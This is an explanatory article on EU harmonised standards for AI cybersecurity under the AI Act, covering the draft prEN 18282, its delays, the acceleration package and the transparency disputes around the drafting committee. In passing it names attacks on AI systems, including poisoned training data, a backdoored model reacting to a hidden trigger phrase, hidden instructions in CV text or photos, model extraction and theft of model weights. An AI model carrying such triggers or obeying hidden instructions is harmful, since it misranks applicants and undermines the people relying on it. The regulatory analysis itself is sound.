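# Harmonised European standards on AI cybersecurity and the presumption of conformity

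## What harmonised standards are and which AI security duties they could cover

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that the European Commission requests in support of an EU law. Once the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, anyone who follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Toys, lifts and medical devices have had such standards for decades, but AI is only beginning to get them. European committees are drafting standards for the AI Act, which the EU published in July 2024 and amended in 2026, and one of these standards deals with cybersecurity.

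A standard lets outsiders check a company's claims against criteria that the company didn't write alone. Suppose a company training one of the world's most capable AI models says the model is well protected against theft. To check this, an outsider such as a regulator or insurer needs to know which attackers the model should be protected against (a lone criminal, or a foreign intelligence service with years to spend), which safeguards should stop them, and what test result would show that the safeguards had failed. Without a standard, if the company supplies all these answers itself, the outsider can find out little more than whether the company followed its own plan.

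In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) describes a wider version of this problem. In her account, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the providers of such models, is enforcing the AI Act against criteria that those providers partly set themselves. She writes about safety decisions in general, such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and proposes a public taxonomy of these choices rather than a standard. The problem seems at least as serious for security, because a provider has good reasons not to publish the details of its defences.

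### How the law and the standards divide the work

Since 1985, legislators working on EU product law have tended to write broad requirements into the law and leave the technical detail to standards bodies. For instance, the toy safety rules require toys for children under three, and any parts that come off them, to be too large for a child to swallow or inhale. The harmonised standard EN 71-1 provides a test for this, in which a toy or part fails if it fits entirely inside a small cylinder. Manufacturers, laboratories and customs officers can all run the test and should get the same result.

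The broad legal requirements for AI security are finished, but the detailed standards are not. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity from some AI systems and an "adequate" level from some AI models, but it gives no test for either.

Harmonised standards are voluntary. A provider may meet the law by other means, but then has to show that those means are enough. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards explains that following a cited standard moves the burden of proof to the authorities, who then have to disprove conformity. The quality of the tests therefore matters a good deal, even though nobody has to use them.

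The Commission, the EU's executive, starts the work with a standardisation request, a decision in which it asks the standards bodies for named standards by a set date. EU law recognises three such bodies: CEN, the European Committee for Standardisation, which covers most industries; CENELEC, its sister organisation for electrical engineering; and ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. The Commission did not address its AI Act request to ETSI. According to Poireault (2026), in *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*, ETSI began the approval process in August 2026 for 17 standards under the Cyber Resilience Act, a related law that sets security rules for hardware and software products.

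CEN and CENELEC do their AI work in a joint committee, JTC 21, which they set up in June 2021. Its experts come from industry, academia and civil society, and join through their national standards bodies. Its Working Group 5 is drafting the cybersecurity standard. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is not one of the three European standards bodies, but it published *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (2023) two months before the Commission sent its first AI request.

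### Article 15(5): high-risk AI systems

The Act classes an AI system as high-risk in two cases, both with exceptions. The first is when the system is a product that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one. The second is when it serves one of the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as education, law enforcement or recruitment. A program that reads CVs and ranks applicants for an employer is a typical Annex III system and is the example used here.

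The security duty for these systems is in Article 15(5). In the wording that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* reproduces, they must be resilient against "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". The paragraph then names five kinds of attack or weakness that are peculiar to AI:

- Data poisoning is tampering with the training data. Someone slips fabricated CVs into the data set, and the finished tool favours graduates of one college.
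- Model poisoning is tampering with a ready-made component that the vendor builds on, for example a downloaded language model that reacts to a hidden trigger phrase.
- Adversarial examples are inputs designed to cause a mistake. An applicant might add a line of white text on a white page, which the recruiter never sees and which pushes the score up.
- Confidentiality attacks draw out information that the system ought to keep to itself, such as whether a particular person's CV was in the training data.
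- Model flaws have no definition in the Article. The term could take in almost any weakness of the model that an attacker can exploit.

The provider must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for these attacks. This is fairly specific for a statute, but it does not set how many doctored CVs may get through before the tool counts as insufficiently resilient. Other parts of the same Article deal more with measurement. Providers must declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and the Commission must encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness. The provision on benchmarks also refers to "other relevant performance metrics", which could perhaps include cybersecurity, though it is not named there.

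CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *Artificial intelligence: Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), usually known as prEN 18282, is meant to fill the gap. Its scope repeats the list of attacks from Article 15(5) nearly word for word. It leaves out conventional security, meaning the protection of the ordinary servers, networks and software on which an AI system runs. The draft acknowledges that the system's security also depends on these, and refers to existing ICT security standards for them.

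This is narrower than the legislators intended. Under Recital 76 of the AI Act, which mentions attacks through the underlying ICT infrastructure, providers should take that infrastructure into account as appropriate. Recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, guide its interpretation but create no duties of their own. A vendor could presumably satisfy prEN 18282 in full and still run the CV tool on a badly configured server.

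### Article 55(1)(d): the most capable general-purpose models

A general-purpose AI model, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Google's Gemini, is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that other firms can build into their own products. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models, such a model has systemic risk under the Act if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it. Article 51(2), cited by the law firm Taylor Wessing, presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has taken more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic on a computer). The provider can contest the presumption.

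artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. This duty does not list attacks or mention preventing, detecting or responding to them. The European Commission's *Recital 114* makes clear that it applies whether the provider offers the model on its own or inside another product.

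The European Commission's *Recital 115*, in the same online edition of the Act, lists the risks providers should consider: accidental model leakage, unauthorised releases, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and theft. It suggests securing model weights, algorithms, servers and data sets through operational security, security policies, and digital and physical access controls. This helps in guessing what "adequate" means, but it is only a list of topics, so a company with excellent security and one with mediocre security could both report that they had considered every item.

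Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are the clearest example of what is at stake. They are stored as files, and the provider cannot take back a copy once someone else has it. Whoever has the copy can run the model on their own hardware, where the provider cannot monitor it, or train it further until it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

### Where the two duties part

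The applicant with the white text wants the CV tool to keep running but give a wrong answer. Someone who steals a frontier model's weights wants a copy, and the original keeps working as before. Security for the CV tool protects the integrity of a ranking, and a failure mostly harms other applicants, who lose a job they should have been considered for or whose personal data leaks. Security for the weights protects a secret, and a theft may harm people with no connection to the provider, such as the targets of a cyberattack carried out with the stolen model. The likely attackers also differ. Doctoring a CV takes an afternoon and no special skill, whereas a provider guarding frontier weights has to consider intelligence services, organised criminals and its own staff.

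The legal wording partly reflects these differences. Article 15(5) covers third parties who alter a system's use, outputs or performance, and copying a file alters none of them. An employee who leaks the weights is also not obviously a "third party", whereas Recital 115 lists unauthorised releases and accidental leakage.

The requirements for high-risk systems cover some model theft, because a confidentiality attack can be a way of stealing a model. The draft standard prEN 18282 classifies model extraction as a confidentiality attack and specifies in a note that such attacks exploit a system's observable outputs, responses or interfaces. This describes someone who asks a model many questions and trains an imitation on the answers. Breaking into the provider's network and copying the weights file is a matter for conventional security, which CEN-CENELEC placed outside the draft's scope.

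The two duties overlap to some extent. "Circumvention of safety measures" in Recital 115 often means feeding a model crafted inputs, so a test for adversarial examples in a high-risk system might also help test for circumvention. Both duties can also apply to one product. If the CV tool runs on a frontier model, the tool's vendor answers mainly to national authorities under Article 15(5), and the model's developer answers to the AI Office under Article 55(1)(d). But extending prEN 18282 to frontier models would do almost nothing to address the theft of weights by intrusion, which is arguably the most important part of the Article 55(1)(d) duty. General-purpose models would need their own standard, or at least a substantial second part to prEN 18282.

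### The position in December 2026

In its amended form, Article 40 of the AI Act extends the presumption of conformity to general-purpose models and obliges the Commission to issue standardisation requests "without undue delay". Requests for high-risk systems must cover all the requirements. For general-purpose models, the Commission must issue requests "as applicable", which seems to give it some discretion, though how much is debatable.

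So far the Commission has used that leeway. Its request to CEN and CENELEC names ten areas, including cybersecurity, and Commission officials justified it by the free movement of high-risk AI systems within the EU. For general-purpose models, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the Parliament's research service last updated on 21 October 2026, reports that the Commission had not yet issued any request. No later request had appeared in the news by early December. AI is first among the five priorities in the Commission's standardisation programme for 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and CENELEC Welcome the European Commission’s Annual Union Work Programme 2026* (2026), but being listed as a priority does not amount to a request.

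The delay is reportedly deliberate. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, wrote that the Commission wanted to try out the Code of Practice first. Providers can use this voluntary code to show compliance, but it carries no presumption of conformity. Bertuzzi thought companies might go without legal certainty until at least 2030. One reason to wait is that a standard that fixed today's defences could be out of date by the time anyone cited it.

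High-risk systems have a draft security standard, but their security duty does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it, partly because the standards had missed their deadlines. By contrast, the duty for general-purpose models with systemic risk has applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the Office sent providers its first formal requests three weeks later. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Officials are thus already judging what is "adequate" without a harmonised standard.

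CEN's project page, *prEN 18282* (2026), lists 15 May to 14 July 2026 as the enquiry period, when national standards bodies comment and vote on the draft standard for high-risk AI systems. By October, CEN and CENELEC had published only one standard from the request, on quality management.

| Duty | Instrument | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15(5): high-risk AI systems must resist attacks that exploit their vulnerabilities | prEN 18282, a draft harmonised standard | Enquiry period over, standard not yet published or cited. The duty applies from 2 December 2027 (Annex III uses) or 2 August 2028 (regulated products) |
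| Article 55(1)(d): adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models with systemic risk and their physical infrastructure | No harmonised standard; the voluntary Code of Practice in the meantime | No known standardisation request. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |

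## Requesting and drafting the standards, and why they are late

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The cybersecurity standard was still a draft in early December 2026. CEN-CENELEC's attempts to catch up could leave the standard's first edition with known faults.

### From request to citation

The standards bodies may refuse a request from the Commission. Once they accept it, a working group of experts writes a draft, and the national bodies comment and vote on it in a stage called the enquiry. The working group goes through the comments and revises the text, a step known as comment resolution. The revised text goes back to the national bodies for the formal vote, and if they approve it, CEN and CENELEC publish the standard. Before citing the standard, the Commission must assess whether it satisfies the legal requirements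 it aims to cover.

CEN and CENELEC accepted the May 2023 request more than a year before the AI Act was published, so the drafters were working from a bill that Parliament and the Council could still change. A year later, *European AI standardization and the AI Act* (Hilding and Fischer, 2024) still gave early 2025 as the expected delivery date. Both authors worked for Danish Standards, the national body that runs JTC 21's secretariat. By September 2024, CEN and CENELEC were reporting significant delays to the Commission.

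The first deadline for the cybersecurity standard was probably impossible to meet from the start. The German standards body, DIN, records that CEN-CENELEC's project began on 5 November 2024. That left about five months for drafting, enquiry, comment resolution and a vote, though informal work may have begun earlier.

On 23 June 2025, the European Commission replaced the request with its *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025), numbered C(2025) 3871, which set a new deadline of 31 August 2025 for the standards, ten weeks later. The decision also gave CEN and CENELEC two months to submit an updated work plan, so the plan was due about a week before the standards. It seems unlikely that anyone expected CEN and CENELEC to meet the August deadline.

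Sources disagree about the deadline. The decision set it at August 2025, and the European Parliament's research service uses that date and counts the deadline as missed. *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), a set of slides from JTC 21's secretariat that the Council circulated in September 2025, gives August 2026. This may have been a slip, or it may have been the date people were working towards, since the high-risk duties were then due to start that month. It is not disputed that the request expires on 28 February 2027.

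After aligning its cybersecurity draft with the other groups' work, Working Group 5 sent it to the Commission in autumn 2025 for a preview before the enquiry, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The December issue reported that the Commission had identified a series of improvements the draft needed before it could confer a presumption of conformity, and that the drafters were rewriting it comprehensively. They hoped to have a new version before Christmas and to settle the comments on it by the end of January 2026.

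The draft entered the enquiry stage on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date of 27 August 2025 given in CEN-CENELEC's catalogue. The Commission's list of improvements is not public because work on unfinished standards is confidential. The improvements may have concerned substance, such as tests too vague for any system to fail, or form, such as errors in Annex ZA, the table that maps a standard's clauses to the legal requirements they cover.

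The enquiry closed in mid-July, but CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have published the result of the vote. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, still listed the draft as under development in July, and so did Parliament's researchers in late October. The last publication date in the catalogue was 12 January 2027. The working group is most likely still resolving comments or has only just finished.

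At JTC 21's plenary in November 2025, Commission officials said they would assess all the requested standards before the enquiry instead of waiting for finished texts. This should catch defects while they are easier to fix, but it also means that a draft can fail before the public has seen it, as the cybersecurity draft did. There may also be later checks. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* mentions a standard, apparently the one on quality management, that went to its formal vote only after a further review.

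### Why the work has taken so long

The standards bodies, the Commission and outside observers have offered several explanations for the delay. One test is whether they explain why the quality management standard, EN 18286, got through when the others, written by the same committee under the same request, did not.

The size of the committee is a common explanation for the delays, but it probably slowed all the standards and did not determine which would be the latest. Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, described JTC 21 in 2025 as one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the November 2025 plenary. The group working on risk management had to review more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions. ETUC reported that in spring 2025 the committee issued advice on running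 meetings with large numbers of experts, and a separate paper on coping with stress from heavy workloads. But the quality management group, which was part of the same committee, agreed its draft unanimously in October 2025.

The Commission attributed much of the delay to a shortage of technical expertise. JTC 21 had hundreds of members, but the secretariat's slides list the many experts new to drafting standards as a difficulty, and too few members could apparently write a usable requirement. In December 2025 the group drafting the standard on datasets was still asking for more contributions. The shortage is presumably worse in security, where a drafter needs to understand both attacks on machine learning and EU product law.

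The novelty of the subject has also slowed the work. The Commission called the work "technically complex and novel" when it replaced the request, and The European Files, a policy magazine, noted that topics such as trustworthiness still lacked maturity or scientific consensus. The request calls for standards that reflect the state of the art, which it defines as accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest research. This makes drafting harder, because a problem like adversarial examples may have a lot of research but little accepted practice to write down.

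The novelty of the subject fits the evidence well as an explanation for the delays. Companies have run quality management systems for decades, and EN 18286 has an annex that matches its clauses to those of ISO 9001, the general quality management standard. Drafts on bias or on attacks against AI have no comparable model. But standards on mature subjects can also be slow. Smith points out that the revision of Europe's cement standard has been under way for over a decade, and that standards for medical devices, machinery and radio equipment have run late too.

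European committees can often save time by adopting international standards from ISO and IEC, the global standards bodies. But *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan*, a study by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, found that the international standards then under consideration only partly covered the AI Act's requirements. In its 2025 request, the Commission allowed drafters to build on such standards only if they were compatible with the Act's purpose, approach and definitions.

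One source of friction is that the Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas international security standards tend to deal with risks to the organisation that uses them. The draft prEN 18282 still includes a note on cybersecurity risk that draws on ISO/IEC 27000 and refers to harm to an organisation. Under the request, drafters should also avoid long chains of references between standards, and they cannot claim that a standard covers legal requirements if it merely points to another standard that addresses them. JTC 21 therefore had to write much of the material itself.

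JTC 21's decision to write some standards itself can't be the main reason for the delay, because one of those standards, EN 18286, was the first to finish. JTC 21 wrote it because the international equivalent, ISO/IEC 42001, did not cover everything the Act requires. Adam Leon Smith observed in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that it had overtaken an international standard on logging that had consensus but was still waiting for its ballot.

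The timetable was probably too short. The first request allowed 23 months, and the drafters had the final Act for only the last nine. The JRC warned in 2024 that creating a technical standard from the ground up can take a significant amount of time. EN 18286 was the easiest of the standards, with a familiar model and a unanimous working group, yet its formal vote closed 14 months after the April 2025 deadline. Novelty and the lack of experienced drafters seem to better explain why some standards are later than others.

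### The acceleration package of October 2025

By autumn 2025 both deadlines had passed, and the high-risk duties were due to start the following August. The Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee the standards programme, responded on 30 September by postponing any new AI project that did not directly serve the Commission's request. Two weeks later they adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls an exceptional package of measures, meant to make the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

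The package had two main parts. First, a small drafting group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups "for information and final comments". Second, CEN and CENELEC could publish a draft without a formal vote if it did well in the enquiry. In that case, JTC 21 would deal with the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard, which it would start preparing straight after publication.

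Some of the committee's own experts objected. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), by the law firm CMS, reports that several members warned the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, and that drafters argued the streamlined process was likely to seriously harm standardisation. CEN-CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary and allowed under its existing rules, and that the working groups would see every draft before the enquiry, which would stay open to all stakeholders. According to ETUC, JTC 21's chair also drew up an implementation plan that took the experts' concerns into account.

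CEN-CENELEC has a fair point about openness, since anyone who could comment before still can. The critics' case seems stronger on what the comments achieve. A national body might think a draft is mostly good but that one of its tests is useless. On the normal path, it can vote in favour, attach a comment, and expect the working group to deal with the comment before the final text. On the short path, voting in favour may mean accepting the useless test for as long as the first edition lasts. The only way to force a correction is to vote against the draft, and if enough countries did that, the short path would save no time.

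It is unclear how far this applies to the cybersecurity standard. CEN-CENELEC did not name the six drafts, and CMS associates them with trustworthiness, datasets and bias. When ETUC described the rewriting of the cybersecurity draft in December 2025, it mentioned a drafting team but did not link it to the package. The option to skip the formal vote does seem to be open to any of the requested standards, but EN 18286 went through a formal vote anyway. The Lithuanian page for CEN-CENELEC's cybersecurity draft also lists a formal vote as a later stage, though this could be the default sequence.

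### Consequences for a first edition on security

During the enquiry, a researcher might notice that the draft's tests cover hidden text in a CV but not instructions hidden in the applicant's photo. If Working Group 5 resolves the comments before publication, it can add the missing test. If CEN and CENELEC publish straight after the enquiry, the standard will lack that test. Once the Commission cites the standard, the vendor of the CV-ranking tool can follow it fully, benefit from the presumption of conformity and still sell a tool that ranks applicants highly because of instructions hidden in their photos.

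Deferring comments to the next edition is arguably more dangerous for a security standard than for a quality management standard. Unlike a vague clause on staff training, a gap in a security test can get worse over time, because attackers can read the standard to look for what it omits, and their methods improve. An early second edition would help, but it would need its own draft, enquiry and assessment, which can take a long time, as they did for the first edition.

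There are still reasons to accept an imperfect first edition. Without one, each vendor has to invent its own tests and persuade the authorities that they are good enough, which is unlikely to produce better security on average. The Commission can also refuse to cite a standard that doesn't satisfy the Act, and its intervention in 2025 suggests it is willing to. This is a weaker safeguard than comment resolution, though, because the Commission checks whether a standard covers what the law requires, and the law doesn't mention photos.

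The shortcut would be fairly harmless if the comments were mostly about wording, but a bad idea if they showed that the draft omitted attacks or included tests that nothing could fail. A sensible compromise would be to resolve the comments that affect whether a test works and leave the rest for the second edition. JTC 21's plans from November 2025 may allow this, as they still included comment resolution, with strict time limits.

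### How the delay changed the AI Act

The original Act would have applied the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to Annex III uses and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In spring 2025 the Commission still hoped to keep these dates. A spokesperson told Euronews that the Commission might offer "temporary alternative solutions" if the standards were late (Kroet, *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*).

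By November the Commission had changed its approach. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal for an amending law, would have linked the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards "or other support tools". The Commission said that missing standards, missing guidance and the slow designation of national authorities and conformity assessment bodies had caused problems that risked significantly raising compliance costs. Once it decided that enough support was available, the duties would have applied after six months for Annex III uses and after twelve months for regulated products. Even without a decision, they would have applied by 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively at the latest.

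Parliament and the Council kept the postponement but dropped the link. Parliament adopted its position, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), on 16 June 2026, less than seven weeks before the first duties would have started. The resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 set fixed start dates at the proposal's outer limits, 16 months later than in the original Act for Annex III uses and 12 months later for regulated products.

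Each approach puts the risk of further delay on different people. The Commission's proposal would have guaranteed vendors a period to prepare after the support arrived, but they would not have known in advance when it would begin. The phrase "or other support tools" would have weakened this guarantee, since the Commission might have started the period with guidelines alone. Applicants and others whom the Act protects would have waited longer whenever the committee was slow, and companies with experts on the committee would have had a reason not to hurry. Fixed dates remove that incentive and are easier to plan around, but the duties will now apply whether or not the standards are ready, so a vendor may have to prove compliance without them.

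### A timing example

EN 18286 is the only AI standard that has reached citation, so it is the only direct evidence of how long the last stages take. Its enquiry closed on 22 January 2026, and its formal vote closed on 11 June, according to CEN-CENELEC's catalogue. CEN-CENELEC reported its citation on 15 October, and the Commission announced it four days later, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. Citation came just under nine months after the enquiry closed.

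The right-hand column below applies the same intervals to prEN 18282. It is an illustration, not a forecast.

| Step | EN 18286 (quality management) | prEN 18282 (cybersecurity) at the same pace |
|---|---|---|
| Enquiry closes | 22 January 2026 | 14 July 2026 (actual date) |
| Formal vote closes | 11 June 2026 | Early December 2026 |
| Publication | 4 August 2026 (planned date) | Late January 2027 |
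| Citation | Mid-October 2026 | Early April 2027 |

Citation in early April 2027 would come almost eight months before the duties start for Annex III uses and almost 16 months before they start for regulated products. The vendor of the CV tool would have those eight months to test the tool against the standard, fix what fails and complete the paperwork. This is slightly more than the six months the Commission had in mind in its proposal, but a further two-month delay would use up the difference.

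The request's expiry date is a tighter deadline. At this pace CEN and CENELEC would publish the standard about five weeks before the request expires on 28 February 2027, and the Commission would cite it about five weeks after that date. The Commission could probably still cite a standard it had received in time, because its power to cite comes from the EU's general regulation on standardisation, not from the request. Citing a standard published after the request expired would be harder to justify, because a harmonised standard must be based on a request. The simplest solution would be for the Commission to extend the request or replace it again.

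A single case is weak evidence, and prEN 18282 could move faster or slower. It might gain time if CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote, or if the Commission's early review has already dealt with the worst problems. It could also take longer, because its content is harder to agree on than a quality management system. The starting point is slightly uncertain too, because public consultations can close before the overall deadline. National bodies had 12 weeks to vote on EN 18286, and the same period for prEN 18282 would have run to about the end of July.

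Catalogue dates are a poor guide to when a standard will be published. When EN 18286 entered enquiry, CEN-CENELEC planned to publish it on 31 January 2027, but later moved the date almost six months earlier.

The timetable looks less favourable when compared with that of a vocabulary standard for the Cyber Resilience Act, part of CEN-CENELEC's series *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements*. The catalogue allowed about 14 months from the start of that standard's enquiry to its publication. At that pace, prEN 18282 would be published in early July 2027. If citation then took as long as it did for EN 18286, it would follow in mid-September, leaving the vendor 11 weeks.

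The vendor also needs the risk management standard, drafted as prEN 18228, because the security standard, prEN 18282, relies on the provider's overall risk management process and does not set up its own. The German consultation on prEN 18228, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), closed only on 11 November 2026. If the standard moves at the pace of EN 18286, the Commission would cite it in early August 2027, four months before the duties begin for the CV tool.

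## Who writes the standards, and who can read or challenge them

Volunteers write the AI standards, and no public list shows who employs them. Outsiders can comment on a finished draft, but they cannot see the discussions that produced it.

### How to get a seat, and who votes

*Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022) describes the usual route into JTC 21. A company, university, ministry or charity joins a committee of its national standards body, typically for a fee. That committee decides how the country votes and what comments it submits on drafts, and can appoint members as experts to the European working groups. An engineer at the firm that sells the CV-ranking tool could join Working Group 5 this way, with her employer paying for her time and travel.

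CEN and CENELEC do not pay the experts who write the standards. In their code of conduct, they tell these experts to "work for the net benefit of the European community", even against their employers' wishes. This would be hard to enforce, since an engineer whose product would fail a test may sincerely believe the test is bad.

European associations that speak for groups with less money can take part and comment without joining a national committee. Four of them receive EU funding for standards work: SBS for small businesses, ANEC for consumers, ECOS for the environment and ETUC for trade unions. The European Commission wrote in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman that ANEC had experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, while ECOS seemed mainly to monitor the work. SBS leads the group responsible for the standards on risk management and quality management.

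Only the national bodies vote on a standard. Before a draft can leave a working group, the experts must agree unanimously or, failing that, reach consensus. They may reject a country's comment, but that country might then vote against the final text. According to Pouget and colleagues, a group may also settle a dispute by leaving out the controversial part. A security standard could therefore omit a test because the experts couldn't agree on how hard it should be.

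Commission officials attend as observers. They explain the law, comment on drafts and warn of problems that would prevent citation, but they cannot vote and do not take part in the drafting. In February 2026 the Commission had seven officials registered with JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office's regulation and compliance unit. Only one came from the cybersecurity and digital privacy policy unit, and the Commission counted that official among the less active.

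### Who sits on the committee

The best official figure comes from a questionnaire that JTC 21's inclusiveness group sent out in March 2025. It asked about experts' nationality, gender and the interests they represented. In a one-sentence summary of the result, the European Commission reported that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts.

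This is weak evidence that industry is in the minority. The Commission gave no response rate and no separate share for each of the four groups, and it said it held no official statistics. The "independents" are a particular problem, because a self-employed consultant might be counted among them even if most of her income comes from one large technology company. If independents were a fifth of the experts and half of them worked mainly for industry, the non-industry majority could easily disappear.

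A headcount is also a poor measure of influence. Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues that a few large companies dominate the work. That could be true even if the survey is accurate, since an expert whose employer pays for two days a week can write far more text than an academic who joins a call once a month. The small drafting group of October 2025 consisted of experts who were already active, which probably favoured organisations that could spare the staff time.

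EU grants reduce the imbalance somewhat. The Commission gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year, SBS €1.65 million, ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000. These sums have to cover all their standards work, of which AI is a small part. The Commission acknowledged that the four associations still struggle with the length and cost of the process and with a shortage of skills.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

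In January 2025 the European Commission answered written questions from Corporate Europe Observatory, which had objected that JTC 21 published neither minutes nor a list of participants. The Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) describes transparency as a key principle of the standards bodies. But the Commission also said that it was not responsible for what those bodies produced or how, and that copyright and data protection prevented wide sharing of the minutes.

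In May the group formally requested the experts' affiliations and the agendas and minutes of one working group. On 16 July, before it had an answer, it complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open the minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. In August the Commission answered the May request, saying it did not hold the information.

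European Ombudsman Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. Her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, contains 13 questions. She also found the Commission's position on responsibility difficult to reconcile with *James Elliott Construction*, a 2016 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice required the Commission to subject the drafting of harmonised standards to "detailed monitoring".

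The Commission conceded that point in its reply of 12 February 2026, accepting that it had to monitor the process and check the results. It conceded little on access. It explained that five officials in its lead unit could open JTC 21's folders on the standards bodies' platform, but that the only affiliation shown there for each expert was the national body that had appointed them. It also argued that it had to refuse requests for preparatory documents because disclosure would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests.

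It rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21. Those rules require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would prevent any company that provides AI systems from sending anyone.

Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, was not fully satisfied. In her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked for a meeting by mid-June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness from the standards bodies.

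The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November and found no maladministration, according to *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, that it subjects their standards to meaningful review, and that it was working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged it to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and added a series of suggestions. Her office announced the outcome on 27 November in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

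The outcome is modest for the complainant. The Ombudsman cannot compel the Commission, and the Commission has limited power over private standards bodies. The enquiry on prEN 18282 is also over, so more openness would mainly help with later editions and other standards. The Commission's obvious way to press for it is the standardisation request. The 2025 request already obliges CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on who takes part. If the Commission extends or replaces that request, it could ask them to publish participants' affiliations too, though they could refuse.

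### The case for confidential drafting

CEN-CENELEC set out its rules in a statement annexed to the European Commission's reply. Under these rules, working documents should stay within the bodies that cooperate on the standards, and the public can comment through the national members during the enquiry. CEN-CENELEC added that it had done more than usual to inform people about the AI work, with a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. Its code of conduct prohibits participants from revealing who said what in a meeting unless the official minutes record it or the speaker agrees.

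Some of this confidentiality has good reasons. Consensus depends on people changing their minds, and a vendor's engineer will find it easier to concede a point if her employer's competitors can't quote her afterwards. An expert in a security group may also want to describe a weakness that nobody has fixed yet.

These reasons do not justify keeping the affiliations secret. Copyright protects texts, not information about where someone works. Data protection is a better argument, but JTC 21 could publish the number of experts from each organisation without naming anyone. The Commission also objected that disclosing the composition of groups might affect CEN-CENELEC's business model, but it is hard to see how a list of employers would reduce sales of standards.

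### Paying to read the standard

National standards bodies sell standards, and the income helps fund the system. The German edition of the draft prEN 18282 costs about €150 for 57 pages. A vendor can easily afford this, but it may be a lot for a rejected job applicant who wants to know what attacks the tool that screened their CV had to withstand. The draft also refers to other standards that are for sale, which adds to the cost.

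The Court of Justice weakened this model on 5 March 2024 in *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P). The Commission had refused to give two non-profit organisations copies of several harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that an overriding public interest therefore justified disclosing them.

The European Commission reads the judgment narrowly. It accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law, but argues that a standard becomes part of that law only when it is cited, because it creates no presumption of conformity before then. On this reading, the ruling does not cover drafts, minutes or expert contributions. The European Ombudsman pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might extend to minutes and lists of participants.

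| Document | Who can read it |
|---|---|
| Working drafts and minutes | Committee participants and a few Commission officials |
| Enquiry draft, such as prEN 18282 | Anyone who buys it or reviews it through a national body during the enquiry |
| Published standard without citation | Anyone who buys it |
| Cited standard, such as EN 18286 | Anyone who buys it or requests it from the Commission |

The last row shows the main practical change since the ruling, which for AI began only with the citation of EN 18286 in October 2026. The standards are still sold. At a hearing held by the EESC (2026), the EU's advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, the Commission's head of standards policy summed up the case law as requiring standards to be "public, free, and accessible". This goes further than the Commission's formal position, under which a reader must request each standard.

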